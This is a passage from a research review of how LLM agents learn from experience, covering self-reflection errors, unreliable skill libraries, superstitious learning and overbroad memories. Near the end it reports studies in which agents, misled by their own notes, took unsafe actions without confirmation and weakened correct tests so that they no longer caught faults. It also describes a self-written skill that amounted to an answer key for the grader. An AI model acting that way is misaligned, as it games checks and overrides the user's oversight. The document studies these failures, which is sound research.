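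The original comparison has a fourth row, for HotpotQA, with 46 of 100 questions frozen and an average repetition rate of 0.059. These numbers aren't comparable with those in the other rows, because here "frozen" means that the agent never answered the question correctly in seven attempts, and 0.059 is the share of wrong answers that it corrected from one attempt to the next. Dixit and colleagues contrast this 5.9 per cent with 64 per cent for ALFWorld and 83 per cent for WebShop as if all three were correction rates, but the last two are the average repetition rates of the frozen tasks, where a higher number is worse. Their claim that the agent corrected itself nearly ten times as often on HumanEval as on HotpotQA seems to come from the same confusion, because the repetition rate for HumanEval is 0.59.

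### Letting a program pick out the failed steps

One remedy for invented causes is to have the model start from evidence it can't invent. Dixit and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on the 16 frozen tasks. In the first, the model was prompted to quote the failed action and the environment's response, then give the cause in one sentence, then write a new plan. The agent then solved the same two lamp tasks as it did with no memory.

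In the second, an ordinary program searched the trajectory for actions that received the response "Nothing happens" and for identical actions repeated in a loop. It added these to the reflection prompt, along with the original task line. The prompt also told the model not to invent its own interpretation. The target object now appeared in 134 of 156 notes (86 per cent), and the repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved three tasks instead of two.

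The third was another lamp task. In its first three attempts, the agent had followed a search route that belonged to a different room. Once the prompt included the failed command, the agent looked for another lamp and succeeded. The detailed evidence had already been in the trajectory, and the program only made it harder to overlook. This suggests that a pass-or-fail verdict is only part of the problem.

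The rise to 86 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt supplied the task line and asked for exact object names. A model could give those names and still be wrong about why it failed. One extra solved task in a single run could also be luck.

The researchers tested the same idea on the four frozen HumanEval problems, using a program to extract the failed test and the type of error. The agent solved two of the four both before and after this change, but not the same two. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44 because the agent solved two problems on the first attempt, so it wrote no notes for them and their rate counted as zero. In the other two, repetition rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. The researchers nevertheless take the lower average as confirmation that the method works on code. They also list problem 84 as still failing in their discussion,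 but as solved on the first attempt in their table and a later remark.

Switching to a stronger model changed the notes more than the results. With gpt-4o-mini and the ordinary Reflexion prompt, all 142 notes named the correct object, yet the agent solved only the two lamp tasks that gpt-3.5-turbo had solved without memory. In one task, the agent wrote its notes as numbered plans and began issuing lines from them as commands. The environment returned "Nothing happens" to every such command for nine attempts in a row.

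In *Experience Memory Graph*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare failed attempts with successful expert attempts instead of asking a model why the agent failed. Their system turns each attempt into a graph of decisions, matches failed graphs with successful ones, and stores the changes that would turn one into the other, such as an action to add or remove. They report better results than reflection methods on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The method needs expert solutions, which an agent working on a new kind of task won't have.

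### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the *Honest Lying* experiment with a 2026 model. The closest evidence comes from tests in which a model reads the record of a failed attempt and has to find the step that caused the failure.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on this task, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The models found the right step in 43 to 52 per cent of short transcripts, which average 9 steps, and in 25 to 39 per cent of long ones, which average 29. The results on long transcripts are far better than guessing, but an agent that wrote a lesson from each of those failures would usually blame the wrong step. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 63 short and 28 long transcripts, so the ranking of the models means little.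 The transcripts also came from other agents, and a model might do better or worse at explaining its own failures.

The same researchers found that the internal activations of smaller models contain more information about the failure than the models' answers do. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of a seven-billion-parameter model, using transcripts with known failure steps. The classifier found the right step in 48 per cent of the short transcripts, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14 per cent. Better methods might therefore get better diagnoses from the same model, although the researchers did not test the classifier method on the large commercial models.

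The accuracy of a diagnosis also depends on how the model is prompted. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1, when given a list of typical errors and asked directly, found the failed step in under 4 per cent of cases on another set of trajectories. A structured analysis that separates root causes from their later symptoms found it in 28 to 31 per cent.

None of these tests shows whether a wrong diagnosis does harm later. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied both the accuracy of diagnoses and the later harm from wrong ones. They collected 1,821 recorded attempts from six kinds of task, in which two AI models had marked the main failures and human experts had settled the disagreements. They then asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether each attempt contained a failure worth addressing, at which steps it occurred, and what caused it. Both models answered the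 first question correctly about 94 per cent of the time, but each got all three right in fewer than 30 per cent of attempts, most often failing at diagnosis.

In a second test, agents learned from recorded failures, then took over another attempt just before the same type of mistake would occur. Agents avoided single-action mistakes in 48.5 per cent of cases where the model had answered all three questions correctly, and in 37.3 per cent of the rest. Recognising that a failure had occurred made no reliable difference.

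When the model located the failure but misexplained it, agents avoided the mistake only about 21 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent when the model had not located it, as calculated from the published group sizes. Huang and colleagues suggest that such a diagnosis may mislead the agent. That is plausible, because the agent will recall a note about the right moment just when the note's wrong advice can do damage. But the comparison pools six kinds of task, and the failures that are easiest to locate may also be the hardest to avoid. The models' answers to the questions were also separate from the notes that the agents stored.

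Correct diagnoses were rarest in travel planning, where all six agents that learned from past failures scored lower (36.5 to 40.9 per cent) than the agent without memory (41.1 per cent).

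## Skills saved as working that do not work

A false-positive skill is one saved to the library as working although it does not do what its description says. A model that reads a false note can still ignore the false part, as the agent with the mug did, but a skill stored as code runs as written, and other skills may call it.

A working skill can also cause a failure if the system retrieves it for the wrong task. Suppose an agent needs a wooden shovel and calls a stored program that makes a stone one. The search is at fault if the program's description says "stone shovel", but if it says "wooden shovel", the skill is broken and was wrongly saved as working. Running the skill on the task in its description distinguishes the two cases, which matters because better search can't fix a broken program. Wang and colleagues tested Voyager's search on 309 cases and found that the right skill was among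 the five retrieved 96.5 per cent of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the retrieved programs worked.

### How a program entered Voyager's library

Voyager sets its own tasks and goes through these steps for each one.

| Step | What happens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task | GPT-4 proposes a task, given the agent's belongings, its surroundings and its record of finished and failed tasks. | Model |
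| Code | GPT-4 writes a program, with retrieved skills in its context. | Model |
| Execution | The program runs in Minecraft. GPT-4 receives any error, and progress messages such as one listing missing materials. | Game |
| Verdict | Another instance of GPT-4, the critic, decides whether the task is done and suggests changes if it isn't. | Model |
| Storage | The program enters the library, and GPT-3.5 writes a description from the code. | Model |

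After a negative verdict, GPT-4 revises the program using the messages, the errors and the critic's advice. If the agent hasn't succeeded after four rounds, it moves on to another task.

A model assesses whether the program's results in the game count as success. Wang and colleagues chose this design to avoid writing a separate check for every task GPT-4 might generate.

The critic receives the agent's state after the run, including its inventory, equipment and hunger level. Wang and colleagues don't list the program or the inventory before the run among its inputs. Its prompt contains worked examples with rules of thumb. Under these rules, a task to kill a zombie counts as completed if the inventory contains rotten flesh, and a task to eat something counts as completed if the hunger bar is full.

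These rules fail in predictable cases. A program that did nothing would pass if the flesh came from an earlier zombie or the bar was full from the start. The booking system's "OK" has the same problem.

Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by restricting the tasks Voyager attempts. They prompted GPT-4 to avoid tasks that can't be confirmed from the player's status, such as placing torches or digging a hole of a given size. Most of the remaining tasks leave something countable in the inventory, which probably made Voyager's verdicts more reliable than those of an agent whose users choose its tasks.

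In the researchers' example of a misjudgement, the agent had killed a spider, but the critic didn't recognise the string in the agent's inventory as proof. Missing a success like this wastes work but doesn't add a bad skill to the library. The researchers don't report how many times the critic mistook a failure for a success.

Even so, one of the five printed skills, craftWoodenPlanks, contains a fault. It looks for a log in the inventory and stores the log's type. If there is no log, it calls another skill to mine one, but then chooses which planks to make from the type it stored before mining. That type is empty, so it tries to craft an item with no name. As printed, the skill works only when the agent already has a log.

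A critic that judged a run starting with a log had no reason to reject this program. The fault is also easy to miss later, because the failed call leaves a log in the inventory, so the next call succeeds. Three of the other four printed skills use a tool or material without checking that the agent has it, although GPT-4 was instructed in the prompt to always check. The critic judged one run from one starting point, but a skill's description covers every situation in which an agent might call it.

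### What removing the critic showed

Wang and colleagues also ran Voyager without the critic, and it discovered 73 per cent fewer different items. They call self-verification the most important of the three kinds of feedback, ahead of the game's messages and program errors.

The experiment doesn't show that the critic's verdicts were accurate. Without the critic, the agent spent four rounds on every task, even if its first program worked, so it could attempt at most 40 tasks in a full run of 160 rounds. With the critic, it could move on after one round and attempt up to 160. Removing the critic also deprived the agent of its advice. Much of the 73 per cent drop may have come from time spent revising programs that already worked, and even a mediocre judge could save some of that time.

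Four new tasks in a fresh world, such as making a compass, give better evidence that the library was useful overall. With its stored skills, Voyager needed 18 to 21 rounds on average and succeeded in all three attempts at each task. Without them, it needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed one attempt.

### When skills call other skills

Voyager's prompt tells GPT-4 to reuse stored programs when it writes new ones. This lets the agent build complicated skills quickly, but it also lets faults accumulate. If a program depends on n skills that each work with probability p, and their failures are independent, it works with probability pⁿ. When each skill works 90 per cent of the time, a program that depends on five skills works 59 per cent of the time, and one that depends on ten works 35 per cent of the time. For a program that depends on five skills to work 90 per cent of the time, each skill would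 have to work about 98 per cent of the time.

If each skill works 90 per cent of the time, failing for instance when no tree is nearby, the agent can often succeed by trying again. But if nine skills in ten work and the tenth never does, 41 per cent of programs built from five skills will contain a broken one and fail on every attempt.

Real skills aren't independent, so 59 per cent is only an illustration. Skills written by the same model may share a mistaken assumption, such as that the agent always carries a pickaxe. If all five fail in the same situations, the program still works 90 per cent of the time. Skills can also interfere with one another. A skill that makes sticks may use up the planks the next one needs, so a program can fail even though each skill passed its own test.

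Running the new program gives the agent another chance to notice a bad component, because GPT-4 sees the error and can write code that avoids it. But the critic judges only whether the new task is done, so the bad component can stay in the library, where the next program can use it. With the planks skill, the agent might not even find the cause. The first run fails but leaves a log in the inventory. If the inventory carries over, the second run succeeds whatever GPT-4 changed in between. A later section describes an experiment on AppWorld with skills that researchers deliberately made wrong.

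### What a self-built verifier let through

Later systems replaced the critic's opinion with tests that a computer runs. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system and compares its tests with the real ones on 84 SkillsBench tasks.

For each task, a session of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 writes one to four skills, using background material from a web search. A separate session of the same model writes the tests. It can see the task and the files the first session produced, but not that session's code or reasoning, so that it doesn't simply adopt the same assumptions. It calculates the expected results itself or searches the web for checkable facts, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. The first session can revise its skills up to three times and stops once all the tests pass. A fresh agent then attempts the task with the finished skills, and the benchmark's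 own tests determine whether it succeeded.

The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Real tests passed | Real tests failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-built tests passed | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| Self-built tests failed | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 41 | 43 | 84 |

Of the 58 tasks whose skills passed the self-built tests, 25 (43 per cent) failed the real tests. If the system had accepted every skill, that share would have been 51 per cent. The self-built tests rejected 18 of the 43 failures, but also 8 of the 41 successes.

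Yan and colleagues conclude that the self-built tests track true outcomes closely enough to be the only basis for accepting skills. The relationship is statistically significant, but a library in which more than two fifths of the accepted skills fail is a poor foundation for other skills. They also report that the self-built tests covered 88.9 per cent of the purposes of the real tests on 15 sampled tasks. That figure doesn't show that the self-built tests were correct, because a test that checks a number against the wrong expected value has the same purpose as one that checks it against the right value.

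Yan and colleagues sort the 25 false positives by cause:

- In 12 cases, the results were nearly right. They passed 81 per cent of the real checks on average but missed a few edge cases, and the benchmark gives no credit for a partial pass.
- In 11 cases, the output had a valid structure but wrong content, such as a well-formed file with incorrect numbers. These passed 52 per cent of the real checks on average.
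- In 2 cases, a chemical similarity search and a code translation, the output passed none of the real checks. The model lacked the knowledge to write meaningful tests.

The middle group is the most worrying for a skill library. A model can easily check that a file has the right columns, but it can't check the numbers without knowing the right answer, which the skill was often supposed to provide. Of the 8 false negatives, 3 failed one or two overly strict tests, and the testing procedure broke down for the other 5.

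These counts are of completed tasks, so they only approximate the number of sound and faulty skills. An agent may fail a task because it misused a sound skill, or pass one even though its skill was faulty. Opus 4.6 passed 25.5 per cent of the time with no skills at all.

There is also some doubt about what counted as passing. Yan and colleagues write that every test had to pass in all five runs of a task. If 41 of 84 tasks had met that standard, the average pass rate would have been at least 49 per cent, but their main results give 43.6 per cent. Perhaps one successful run was enough. If so, some of the 33 agreed successes were unreliable too, and more than 25 skills can't be trusted.

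### Skills written without a trial

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested skills that no one had tried out first. The current version of the benchmark has 87 tasks in areas such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, each with skills that people selected or wrote. In an additional experiment, an agent wrote its own skills instead. It could inspect the task but was told not to solve it. A new agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

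| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points, while curated ones raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. The same agents could evidently use good skills, so they had trouble either writing them or finding the ones they had written.

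The skills in this experiment were used without first being tested or judged to work, so the results don't strictly measure false-positive skills. A bad result could mean that the model wrote poor instructions, but the experiment can't show whether a trial would have exposed them.

Li and colleagues read the records of runs with especially large differences between conditions, and one of their examples comes close to a false-positive skill. The task was to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The self-written skill included a "critical gotcha" that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres, and its script converted the units accordingly. Both agents that used the skill ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that differed from the expected answer by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against assuming millimetres. But ten days later,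 the benchmark's maintainers changed the grader to accept the millimetre reading as well, so it isn't certain that the self-written skill was wrong.

In another case, a skill for reading vital signs from radar data included a plausibility check with limits so loose that the script's implausible output passed.

More often, the new skills had no effect because the agent didn't open them. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned them. This makes the overall result harder to interpret, because these two agents had the largest losses, more than 11 points each, and skills that an agent never opens can't mislead it. Either the audited runs were unusual, which is possible because Li and colleagues chose extreme cases, or something besides the skills differed between the conditions. Missing runs can explain little of the losses. Even if all of them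 counted as failures, they would account for about 1 point with Codex and 3 with Gemini CLI.

With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes took the place of completing the task. In one run, the agent writing the skill produced a correct 3D file but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been instructed not to solve the task. The run ended before the agent assigned to solve it had produced anything.

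The clearest success for self-written skills is also doubtful. An agent used a self-written skill to pass a web-design task that it had failed with the curated skill. But the self-written skill named the faulty components of that website and listed the elements the grader would check, so it was closer to an answer key than to a reusable skill. Testing it on the same task would not have revealed this problem.

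An earlier version of SkillsBench reported a loss of only 1.3 points from self-written skills, the figure that Jiang and colleagues cite. In that version, as Yan and colleagues describe it, the agent wrote one to five skills in a single pass and used them immediately. An agent that has just written a skill still has the skill and the reasoning behind it in context, so unopened skills would rarely have been a problem. Yan and colleagues repeated this procedure and found a loss of 1.6 points with Opus 4.6 but a gain of 7.2 points with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The newer version separates a skill's author from its user, which is closer to how stored skills work in practice, but losses can then come from the user not finding a skill as well as from poor content. The benchmark's tasks and models also changed, so the procedure may not explain the whole difference between the two versions' results.

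### What testing adds

Researchers report better results from systems that test their skills. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes skills while working on a task. If a skill includes code and comes with tests, the system runs them and doesn't register the skill until they pass. Text-only skills get weaker checks, such as whether the procedure ran without problems in the attempt that produced it. Lin and colleagues say that passing is "not a guarantee of correctness".

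On 75 SkillsBench tasks, their agent passed 46.95 per cent with no skills, 53.42 per cent with skills it wrote itself and 59.67 per cent with skills written by humans. On the tasks for which it had successfully created skills, it passed 85.24 per cent with its own and 81.17 per cent with the human ones.

That comparison favours the agent, because it includes only the tasks for which the agent managed to write a skill. The figures are consistent with a subset of 47 of the 75 tasks, with the other 28 counted as failures, since 47/75 of 85.24 is 53.42. If so, human-written skills would have achieved a pass rate of about 24 per cent on those 28 tasks. The self-written skills were competitive where the agent could produce them, but it apparently couldn't do so for more than a third of the tasks.

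The tests may not have made the difference. Lin and colleagues report that Codex and Claude Code, running on the same model, also did better with their own skills than with none. But in the experiment by Li and colleagues, self-written skills lowered the score of Codex with GPT-5.5 by 11.3 points. The agent, the model and most of the tasks were apparently the same, so how an agent writes and receives its skills seems to matter a great deal.

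The system in *OPENSKILL* also produced useful skills, despite its many false positives. They raised the pass rate on SkillsBench with Opus 4.6 from 25.5 to 43.6 per cent, close to the 44.5 per cent achieved with human-written skills. Creating them took about 749,000 tokens per task, roughly nine times as many as a single attempt. But the researchers tested each set of skills on the same task the system had written it for, so the gain shows that preparing for a task helps but is weaker evidence that the skills would work on other tasks.

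Yan and colleagues also isolated the effect of testing in a comparison that used Opus 4.6 on SocialMaze, a set of social reasoning problems such as identifying a spy in a group.

| Skills | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| Self-written, without web search or tests | 74.5% |
| Self-written, with web search only | 80.6% |
| Self-written, with tests only | 80.8% |
| Self-written, with both | 82.7% |

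Untested skills based only on what the model already knew lowered the agent's score by about 7 points. Testing the skills recovered most of that loss, but without web search the agent still scored slightly lower than with no skills. Even with both testing and web search, the improvement over no skills was 1.1 points, which could be chance.

More revision made the skills worse. The agent scored 82.7 per cent with a limit of three rounds of revision, 79.9 per cent with five and 78.0 per cent with ten. With a limit of five or ten, it would have done better with no skills. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, meaning that the skills are adapted to the self-built tests rather than to the task. Some of those tests are wrong, and each further round is another chance to change the skills to pass them.

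## Superstitious learning: crediting a success to the wrong action

Even when an official grader confirms a success, the agent has to work out which of its actions caused it. If it picks one that made no difference, it records the success with the wrong cause. This error is called superstitious learning. Psychologists studied it in pigeons, and organisation theorists in firms, long before language models existed.

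### Food by the clock

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described how hungry pigeons behaved when they were fed by a clock. Every 15 seconds, a hopper swung into reach for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a ritual so distinct that two observers could agree on how many times the bird performed it. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

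Skinner proposed that a bird tends to repeat whatever it was doing when food arrived. If the next food comes soon, the bird is probably doing the same thing again, which strengthens the habit. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. By this explanation, a longer wait should weaken the effect, because the bird has time for more actions that no food follows. Skinner found that an interval of 15 seconds between feedings was very effective and a minute much less so.

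Once a ritual was established, it took little reinforcement to maintain. One bird had learned to hop from its right foot to its left. After Skinner switched off the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped, and it started again when the food returned. Skinner compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck, who need only a few coincidences to keep a ritual going through many failures.

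Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with four pigeons and recorded what each bird did in every second after a feeding. Food came regardless of the birds' behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Soon after eating, when no more food was due, the birds turned, flapped their wings or moved along the wall. Later in the interval, each bird settled into one action and continued it until the food came. With one exception, that action was pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

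This is hard to reconcile with Skinner's explanation, which implies that the action most often followed by food should grow stronger. Three of the four birds at first held their heads in the feeder opening when food came, but after some sessions this abruptly disappeared and pecking replaced it. Since food makes pigeons peck, Staddon and Simmelhag argued that the behaviour was mostly feeding behaviour in anticipation of food, not a habit built by coincidence. They didn't think this explained every case, because one bird kept its head in the feeder until the schedule changed.

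Skinner stood by his account. In *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he had repeated the observation many times, often in lectures, and that the form of each bird's ritual was unpredictable.

The dispute matters for agents because an agent may not have learned a habit from the successes that follow it. If an agent lists a folder's files at the start of every task, it may be following a stored lesson, or it may have picked up the habit in training. Deleting the lesson and rerunning the agent would show which explanation is right.

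### Firms in good times and bad

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, apply the idea to organisations. They write that superstitious learning occurs when "the subjective experience of learning is compelling" but people have misread how actions and outcomes are connected. It often happens when what the organisation did has little effect on whether the result counts as a success. In very good times, or with low targets, almost any routine succeeds, so a firm becomes committed to the routines it happened to use early on. In very bad times nothing succeeds, and the firm keeps replacing its routines without finding one that works.

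Targets can have the same effect. If a firm quickly adjusts its target to its latest performance, its results will always be close to the target, and whether they land just above or just below is nearly a matter of chance. The firm will still treat one result as a success and the other as a failure.

*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* tested the idea on mergers between US banks. Mergers performed worse when managers believed their earlier acquisitions had been more successful, and this relationship grew stronger with experience. The pattern could arise because managers drew false lessons from earlier deals or because they became careless.

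Levitt and March also explain why more activity doesn't solve the problem. Organisations often make small changes in quick succession, so each situation changes again before anyone has enough observations to understand it, and the likely result is random drift. Levitt and March recommend smaller or less frequent changes, though this means learning less about the alternatives.

An agent with an easy task, like a firm in good times, can succeed with nearly any approach, so its success gives almost no information about the approach it took. ReasoningBank nevertheless prompts the model to explain why the attempt succeeded.

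### The flaky upload

Suppose an agent has to upload a file to an overloaded server that accepts 30 per cent of uploads, whatever the agent does. The first attempt fails. The agent shortens the file name, and the second attempt fails too. It then adds a line to the request header, and the upload succeeds. The agent records that uploads to this server need the extra line.

The agent judged every outcome correctly, so a better judge would not have helped. Its mistake was to treat "it failed before the change and worked after it" as strong evidence that the change helped. If an agent changes something after every failure and stops at the first success, any success after the first attempt will fit that pattern, even if the changes had no effect. The agent will usually succeed, since the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83 per cent.

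The evidence would still be weak if some changes did help. Suppose one change in ten raises the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent and the other nine do nothing. Out of 100 changes, about 6 useful ones and 27 useless ones will be followed by a success. If the agent stores a lesson after each success, about 82 per cent of its lessons will be false.

Comparing a failed attempt with a successful one, as ExpeL does, doesn't stop an agent from crediting the wrong action. On a flaky task, the two attempts may differ in many ways, none of which explains the result.

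The agent needs to compare how often it succeeds with and without the change. Psychologists call the relationship between these two rates a contingency. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) describes a standard test in which the two rates are equal, so anyone who reports a cause is under an illusion. The upload is a test of this kind, but the agent has seen the changed version only once.

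To find out, it would have to run the task repeatedly both ways. If p₁ is the success rate without the change, p₂ the rate with it, and p̄ their average, the number of runs needed in each group is approximately

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when the change has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

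| Success without the change | Success with the change | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | about 10 |
| 30% | 60% | about 42 |
| 30% | 40% | about 356 |

Telling a 30 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one therefore takes about 84 runs in total, whereas Voyager moved on to another task after four rounds. The agent should also mix the two kinds of run in random order, because the server may be busier at some times than others.

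Sometimes fewer runs are needed. If the agent already knows the 30 per cent from a long log, it needs only the runs with the change, about 20 of them. If the task always gives the same result under the same conditions, one more run without the change is enough. An agent that can't do any extra runs could still record that the change worked once and that this may have been luck.

### Where agents differ from pigeons

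Agents are more exposed to superstition than pigeons are in how they form and keep rules. A pigeon's ritual develops through repeated coincidences and fades, if slowly, when the food stops. A language model can write a general rule after a single event, and that rule stays stored word for word until something changes it.

But agents can also reason about causes and test their ideas. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with text files as memory and no assigned task. One agent reached a ledge that had seemed too high, then removed a supporting block and repeated the manoeuvre to find out how high it could climb. In another case, an agent noticed that a throw made while jumping went unusually far and supposed that the object inherited the thrower's velocity. If so, a throw made while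 falling should go less far, and it did when the agent tried it.

The agents weren't always so careful. One compared measurements that weren't comparable and concluded that a ring flew farther because its stable shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage, although the simulation has no aerodynamics.

Another agent's memory contained a note that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The researchers compared five runs with this belief and five with every mention of it erased. The agent built significantly taller towers without the belief, so the note had been hurting its performance. The researchers don't report how the agent came to the belief, so it may have started with an unlucky placement rather than a lucky throw.

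An agent doesn't necessarily drop a false rule when it can see the right answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a maths problem in which the agent's memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling the result. The agent recognised that the correct answer was 61, but followed its memory and answered 122. This single illustrative case doesn't show how often this happens.

### Testing agents with luck

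No published experiment appears to have given agents a flaky task, let them choose their own changes, and checked the causes they recorded, so in that situation the link with pigeons and firms is only an analogy. Two studies come close to such an experiment in different ways.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies memories that contain misleading associations. In ALFWorld, a heating task causes the agent to retrieve memories that mention a microwave, and it also makes going to the microwave the right move. The agent may then learn to go to the microwave whenever its memories mention one, even on a different task. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, a memory system called A-Mem raised accuracy on ordinary ALFWorld tasks from 51.9 to 76.3 per cent. On tasks selected to trigger such associations, it also raised the share of reasoning that relied on them from 10.6 to 39.5 per cent. Because of that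 selection, the second result doesn't measure how common the problem is in normal use.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) is the more direct test, because luck was the only difference between one lesson and another. The study used 256 scenarios, each a recurring job such as sending invoices, with two interchangeable tools. A log of 180 to 365 past runs per tool showed that one succeeded 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the other 50 to 70 per cent. Nakayashiki also scripted an earlier run in which an agent used one of the tools, and assigned its outcome. A model wrote a lesson from that run, following slightly modified ReasoningBank instructions. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the earlier result and the lesson, and named the tool it would call first. Other sessions read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

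Across 11 models, this is how often they chose the worse tool:

| Earlier run | With the lesson | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| The worse tool succeeded by luck | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| The better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% |

Lessons from lucky successes made almost no difference, which counts against a simple comparison with Skinner's birds. However, every model could see hundreds of earlier runs in which the lucky tool had done worse, while the agent with the flaky upload has no such log. The result shows that a lucky success seldom outweighs good evidence, but it doesn't show what happens when the agent has little other evidence. The scripted agent also gave no reason for choosing the worse tool, so the model that wrote the lesson had no argument to repeat.

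Chance failures misled some models despite the log. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1 per cent of the time after reading its own lesson from such a failure, whereas Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Some of these choices weren't clear mistakes, because in half of the scenarios the models weren't told in the log whether failures were independent of one another, and could reasonably take a recent failure as a sign that the tool was broken. The lessons increased the effect of a failure by about 18 percentage points in those scenarios, compared with about 4 points where the models were told that failures were independent.

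Nakayashiki suggests that the wording of the instructions may explain the difference between the two kinds of luck. After a failure, the model has to propose ways to prevent another, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. When he used the same neutral instruction after both outcomes and let the model say that nothing needed to change, the figure fell from 11.6 to 3.1 per cent. He didn't test whether a model with this instruction would still notice a tool that had really broken.

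Nakayashiki published his plan before running the experiment and released all the records, so others can check the counts. But he is the sole author, language models did most of the work, and no outside human has reviewed the study.

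## Lessons that hold in one case and fail in others

An agent can know that it succeeded, identify the right cause, and still be wrong about where else the lesson applies. Suppose it buys running shoes for a customer who is unsure of his size. The shop's returns page offers free returns within 30 days, so the agent orders two sizes, and the customer keeps one pair and sends back the other. The plan worked because returns were free. The agent could store this in several ways:

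| Stored lesson | What happens later |
|---|---|
| "If the size is uncertain, order two." | The agent orders two pairs from a shop that charges for returns. |
| "For this shoe at this shop, order sizes 42 and 43." | The lesson is no help with any other purchase. |
| "If the size is uncertain and the returns page offers free returns on the item, order two." | The lesson works at any shop with such a policy. |

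The first two lessons have the wrong scope. The agent got the outcome and its cause right, but stored the rule too broadly, too narrowly or without its conditions. The third lesson also goes beyond the shop where the agent learned it, but it is safe because it keeps the condition that made the plan work.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, define this formally. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the experience H justifies the lesson, and sc(m) the situations that the stored memory m covers as worded. The memory is too broad if

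sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

which means that it covers at least one situation that the experience doesn't justify. In the same notation, it is too narrow if sc(H) \ sc(m) contains anything.

Their minimal example is an action that is right in one context, c₀, and harmful everywhere else. An agent that follows its note never does harm if the note limits the action to c₀. If the note loses that condition, the agent's rate of harmful actions rises from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that a new situation x is not c₀. For example, suppose an agent learned to "order two" from a real success buying shoes at a shop with free returns. If 30 per cent of later shoe purchases are from shops without free returns, the lesson is bad advice for those purchases.

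An agent can also apply a carefully worded note to a case it doesn't fit. Liang and colleagues call this read-time overgeneralisation, and better wording alone won't prevent it.

### How readily agents drop the conditions

In one experiment, Liang and colleagues had Claude models do small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied that it didn't need to keep asking. A judge model rated 93 per cent of the 599 notes the agents wrote as broader than what the user had said. In one note, the agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". With notes like these in context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66 to 81 per cent of simulated high-stakes tasks, depending on the type, compared with under 1 per cent without memory.

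In a second experiment, the lesson was about how to do a job. Agents first repaired outdated software tests. The code was correct and they couldn't edit it, so updating the test was the right repair. They then received 50 cases in which the test was correct and the code was broken. When Claude Sonnet 5 had its own notes on the earlier repairs, it weakened the test in 82.3 per cent of attempts, so that the test no longer caught the fault. It did this in 3.2 per cent of attempts when it had no memory, and in 0.8 per cent when it had the raw transcripts of the same repairs.

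However, raw transcripts were sometimes harmful, and they raised Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 11.0 to 44.7 per cent. Liang and colleagues chose every later task to fall outside the lesson's proper scope, so these rates don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary work.

### An experiment with correct solutions

The most detailed study of this problem is *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that developed ACE. They studied what happens when a model keeps consolidating its experience, and gave it correct solutions to learn from to rule out bad experience as an explanation.

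The researchers' main test bed, ARC-AGI Stream, generates grid puzzles from six families and seven operations. A puzzle's family determines which objects matter, such as the largest one or those inside a frame, and its operation determines what happens to them, such as recolouring or hollowing out. Because the researchers know the family of every puzzle, they can see when a model merges lessons that don't belong together.

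They compared three ways of using the same solved puzzles:

- In one-pass consolidation, the model reads them all together and writes its lessons once.
- In streamed consolidation, it updates its lessons after each puzzle or small batch, as a working agent would.
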